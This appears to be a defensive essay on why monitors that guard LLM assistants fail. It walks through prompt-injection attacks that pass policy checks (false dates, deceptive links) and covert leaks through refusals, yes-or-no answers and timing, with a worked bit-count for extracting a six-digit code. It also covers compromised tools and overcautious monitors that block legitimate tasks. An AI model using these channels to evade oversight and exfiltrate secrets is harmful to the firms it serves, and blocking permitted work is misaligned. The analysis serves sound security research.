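Suppose Maria asks the assistant to send Jonas a delivery report each morning. The policy permits one message a day to his address, and the assistant sends one with a false date. The monitor allows it because the tool, the recipient and the number of messages are all correct. In Aljumaily and colleagues' tests on real models, the attacks that got past the strongest monitor were of this kind.

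A stricter check of the arguments doesn't help, because a true report and a false one can have the same form. Even if the monitor required a correctly formatted date, or one within the next month, the false date would pass. To reject it, the monitor would need the real delivery date from a source the attacker can't change. If the firm has such a source, the report could take the date from there instead of from the model.

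Deceptive links are slightly easier to control. The gateway can remove links from outgoing messages or permit only listed domains, and it can show where each link leads. An attacker could still link to a permitted domain where outsiders can edit pages, or replace the link with a false telephone number.

Software that detects injected commands cannot replace evidence about the contents. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on 8,400 business emails, some of which differed from a neutral version only by a clause claiming authority. The classifier scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It detects signs of injection, which these emails lacked.

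### Lampson's confinement problem

Bank details can also leave the firm without appearing in any message. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Even if the program can't open anything else, it may pass that data to the program's owner.

Lampson distinguished three routes by which a program can leak data. The program can leave data in storage that its owner reads later. It can encode data in a legitimate channel, such as the amount it bills for its services. Or it can use a covert channel, one that nobody intended for communication, such as its effect on the computer's speed. For Maria's assistant, a permitted reply is a legitimate channel, and the time at which it is sent can be a covert one.

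According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so better code in the monitor doesn't necessarily close it. A monitor that correctly permits some requests and refuses others behaves differently in the two cases, and an attacker may be able to observe the difference.

Lampson proposed letting the customer determine everything the program puts into such channels. The customer would calculate the bill from published prices, as with a purchase order, and the operating system would make the program's visible behaviour match the customer's specification, slowing the program down if necessary. Maria could similarly fix the text and time of a reply before the assistant reads anything private. That works for an acknowledgement of receipt but not for an answer that depends on the firm's accounts. Lampson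 also suggested the easier alternative of accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

### Refusals that carry information

*Causality Laundering*, an April 2026 preprint by Mohammad Hossein Chinaei, examines leaks of information that an agent learns from a refusal. For example, an injected instruction makes an agent try to read a protected file, and the monitor blocks the call. If the error is "permission denied" rather than "file not found", the agent learns that the file exists. It can then mention this in an email that the policy allows. Nothing from the file entered the model's context, so a monitor that tracks only returned data does not link the email to the blocked read.

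An attacker can extend this by having the agent try many files and report which ones were refused. The agent can also pass the result through a harmless tool before sending it, for example by using a calculator to turn it into a number.

Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) is designed to track how a refused call might influence later ones. It keeps a graph of tool calls, their results and the individual fields in those results. When ARM refuses a call, it adds a node for that call and draws a "counterfactual edge" from it to the next call, to record that the agent might have acted differently without the refusal. If a path through such an edge leads to a proposed call, ARM refuses that call as well. ARM can't inspect the model's reasoning, so it treats every refusal as an influence on whatever comes next.

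Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-written scenarios without a language model. One was the refused file. In another, untrusted email text passed through a formatting tool before the agent sent it. In the third, a contact record contained a trusted name and an untrusted address. ARM blocked all three attacks, each in under a millisecond. A deliberately simple comparison version, which checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session, blocked none. Chinaei did not test ARM against full systems such as FIDES or measure false alarms, and he acknowledges that ARM can miss a leak that happens several steps after the refusal.

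The refusal in the file scenario reveals less than it seems to. The monitor refuses because the file's name is on a list of protected names, and it would refuse even if the file didn't exist, so the agent learns only about the list. This suggests a simple defence that needs no graph, in which the gateway decides before looking anything up and returns the same error for forbidden and missing files. This defence doesn't help when the decision itself depends on a secret, as when the assistant may confirm an order only if the firm's account can cover it.

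### Twenty yes-or-no answers

Suppose the assistant's memory contains the firm's alarm code, a random six-digit number, and the policy lets the assistant answer a supplier's questions with "yes" or "no". An injected instruction makes it answer whether the code is at least 500,000. The next question halves the remaining range, and so on. The code has a million possible values, so it holds

$$\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9 \text{ bits},$$

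and 20 answers are enough to identify it, since $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. Every reply complies with the policy. The firm's bank balance could leak in the same way through orders of different sizes.

If an attacker can tell "yes", "no" and a refusal apart, 13 observations are enough to identify one of about a million codes, because $3^{13}$ is about 1.6 million. If each question can test only one exact code, the attacker needs about half a million observations on average.

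Limiting repeated queries reduces the risk. After $k$ yes-or-no answers, the attacker's chance of guessing the code in one try is at most $2^k / 1{,}000{,}000$.

| Answers permitted | Highest chance of naming the code |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.0032% |
| 10 | 0.10% |
| 15 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 100% |

The limit has to cover all questions whose answers could depend on the code, no matter who asks them or in which session. If the limit resets to five answers each day, the attacker learns the code in four days. The firm could change the code whenever the limit runs out, but it can't do the same with a secret like its bank balance. A limit also doesn't protect a secret with only two possible values, such as whether the firm plans to leave the supplier, because a single answer reveals it.

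A low limit also makes an honest supplier with a sixth question wait for Maria, and an attacker can use up the allowance deliberately. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a limit that applies only to suspicious messages. The monitor estimates how many hidden bits a message could carry and deducts them from an allowance for the message's destination. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. The allowance refills at a fixed rate, so a patient attacker can still collect data slowly. Metere also accepts that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

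Timing leaks need their own defence. A random delay makes each measurement less reliable, but an attacker can often repeat the measurement and average the results. Metere notes that only a constant sending rate closes a timing channel completely. If Maria's assistant sent exactly one message every hour, with a filler message when it had nothing to say, the timing would reveal nothing. But urgent replies could wait an hour or longer, and somebody would receive a lot of filler. In *PolicySniff* (2026), moving a rule to a trusted broker suppressed the timing signal that had revealed it, so keeping the rules outside the model may help with some timing leaks.

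### Attacks that provoke refusals

An attacker who can't make the assistant do something harmful may instead try to stop it from doing anything. Chang and colleagues list disrupting the user's task as a possible aim of an injection, and a cautious monitor can make this easier.

If the hidden paragraph makes the model propose a forbidden message, ARM refuses it. ARM also refuses the next call, even if that call is the summary Maria wants to send to Jonas. Read literally, the published algorithm records this second refusal and links it to the following call, so one forbidden proposal would block the rest of the session. Chinaei's remark that ARM can miss delayed leaks suggests that he intended something less strict, but he reports no test of how an agent recovers.

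Detectors can also prevent tasks from finishing. *FocusAgent* (2025) describes an earlier defence in which a language model checked for attacks and stopped the task whenever it found one. It detected attacks well, but tasks under attack could never finish, and false alarms stopped harmless tasks too. *FocusAgent* proposes removing the suspicious text and continuing the task.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* tested Progent with the small model Qwen2.5-7B on part of AgentDojo. Progent cut successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. These figures don't separate refusals that the attacker provoked from those Progent would have made anyway.

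The session store can contain the disruption by giving each email its own session, so a hostile message spoils only its own summary. The gateway can pass unfinished work to Maria, and the mail server can limit how many messages it accepts from one sender. None of these measures guarantees that the assistant will finish a task, so the firm needs another way to do urgent work.

### Compromised tools

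The monitor approves a call to a tool, but the tool's own code determines what happens next. A compromised mail tool could accept an approved message to Jonas, send a copy to a stranger and report success.

ARM offers a partial defence by recording a hash of each tool's input description when the agent first uses the tool, and refusing later calls if the description has changed. But a tool can change its behaviour without changing its description. Lampson thought the only general technical way to ensure that a program does what it advertises was to certify it. He pointed out that a customer who gets wrong results at least has evidence of the problem, which is usually not true of a leak.

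Other components can limit the damage. A spreadsheet tool without network access can't send the figures anywhere, even if its author is malicious. A mail tool needs a connection to the mail server, so the server itself would have to enforce the list of permitted recipients. It could then reject the copy addressed to the stranger, but the tool could still put false information into the message to Jonas.

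### Mistaken plans and harmful requests

Some harm involves no attacker. Suppose Maria asks the assistant to send the March statement to Weber, the firm has two customers of that name, and the planning model picks the wrong one. The monitor allows the message because Maria's request has a high label and both addresses are permitted destinations from the firm's contact list. If each statement carried a customer number, a more specific policy could prevent this error by requiring the recipient's number to match. The assistant could also ask which Weber she meant, or the gateway could hold the message for a few minutes so that she could cancel it.

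Maria might also authorise something harmful herself. An employee with permission to pay suppliers can instruct the assistant to pay an accomplice, and the monitor will treat the instruction as genuine. Chinaei excludes malicious users from ARM's guarantee for this reason.

An honest user can cause the same loss if she believes a false summary. Suppose it lists a new bank account for the supplier. Maria types the new account number into a payment request, and the host labels the request as hers because she wrote it. The attacker's claim began with label 1 and now has label 2, although no software raised the label. The monitor has kept the email from authorising a payment, but Maria can authorise one, and she believed the claim.

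The same deception can mislead anyone who reviews the payment. Hempel and colleagues point out that the oracle in Kairos is also a target, because it must read untrusted content to make its decisions. For payments to new accounts, the firm could require a second employee to ring the supplier on a number already on file. This works because the call provides evidence from outside the email, while a colleague who only reads the same summary adds little.

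### Whether limiting actions is enough

Shkolnikov replies to such objections that the value of a successful injection "stays bounded", because the injection changes only the answer and gives the attacker no direct signal that it worked. This argument is strong in the case of the original attack on Maria, since a false summary is much less serious than the theft of the bank details, and she can compare the summary with the email before acting on it. A firm that rejected the monitor because it can't verify summaries would be exposed to theft as well as false summaries.

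The argument is weaker when people act on the text without checking it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, whose authors work for a company that builds such defences, acknowledges that the unprotected channel grows as agents write more of what people act on.

Limiting an assistant's actions gives almost no protection when all it produces is advice. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) ran 216 conversations between simulated patients and commercial models. Injections succeeded in 94.4% of the trials. In the most dangerous scenarios, which included recommending drugs such as thalidomide during pregnancy, they succeeded in 91.7%. A perfect monitor of tool calls would not have changed either figure, because giving the advice required no tool call. Newer models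 may resist injection better. The harm from a bad recommendation would depend on the patient and on whether a doctor or pharmacist checked it.

The designers of such an assistant could use ordinary code to check part of its advice. The model would put any recommended drug in a separate field, and before showing the answer, the program would compare the drug with the patient's record and a maintained list of drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy. This would stop the thalidomide recommendation if the record showed the pregnancy and the model couldn't name drugs anywhere else in the answer. The program would have no similar list for checking the rest of the answer, which might tell the patient that her symptoms are harmless and that she needn't see a doctor.
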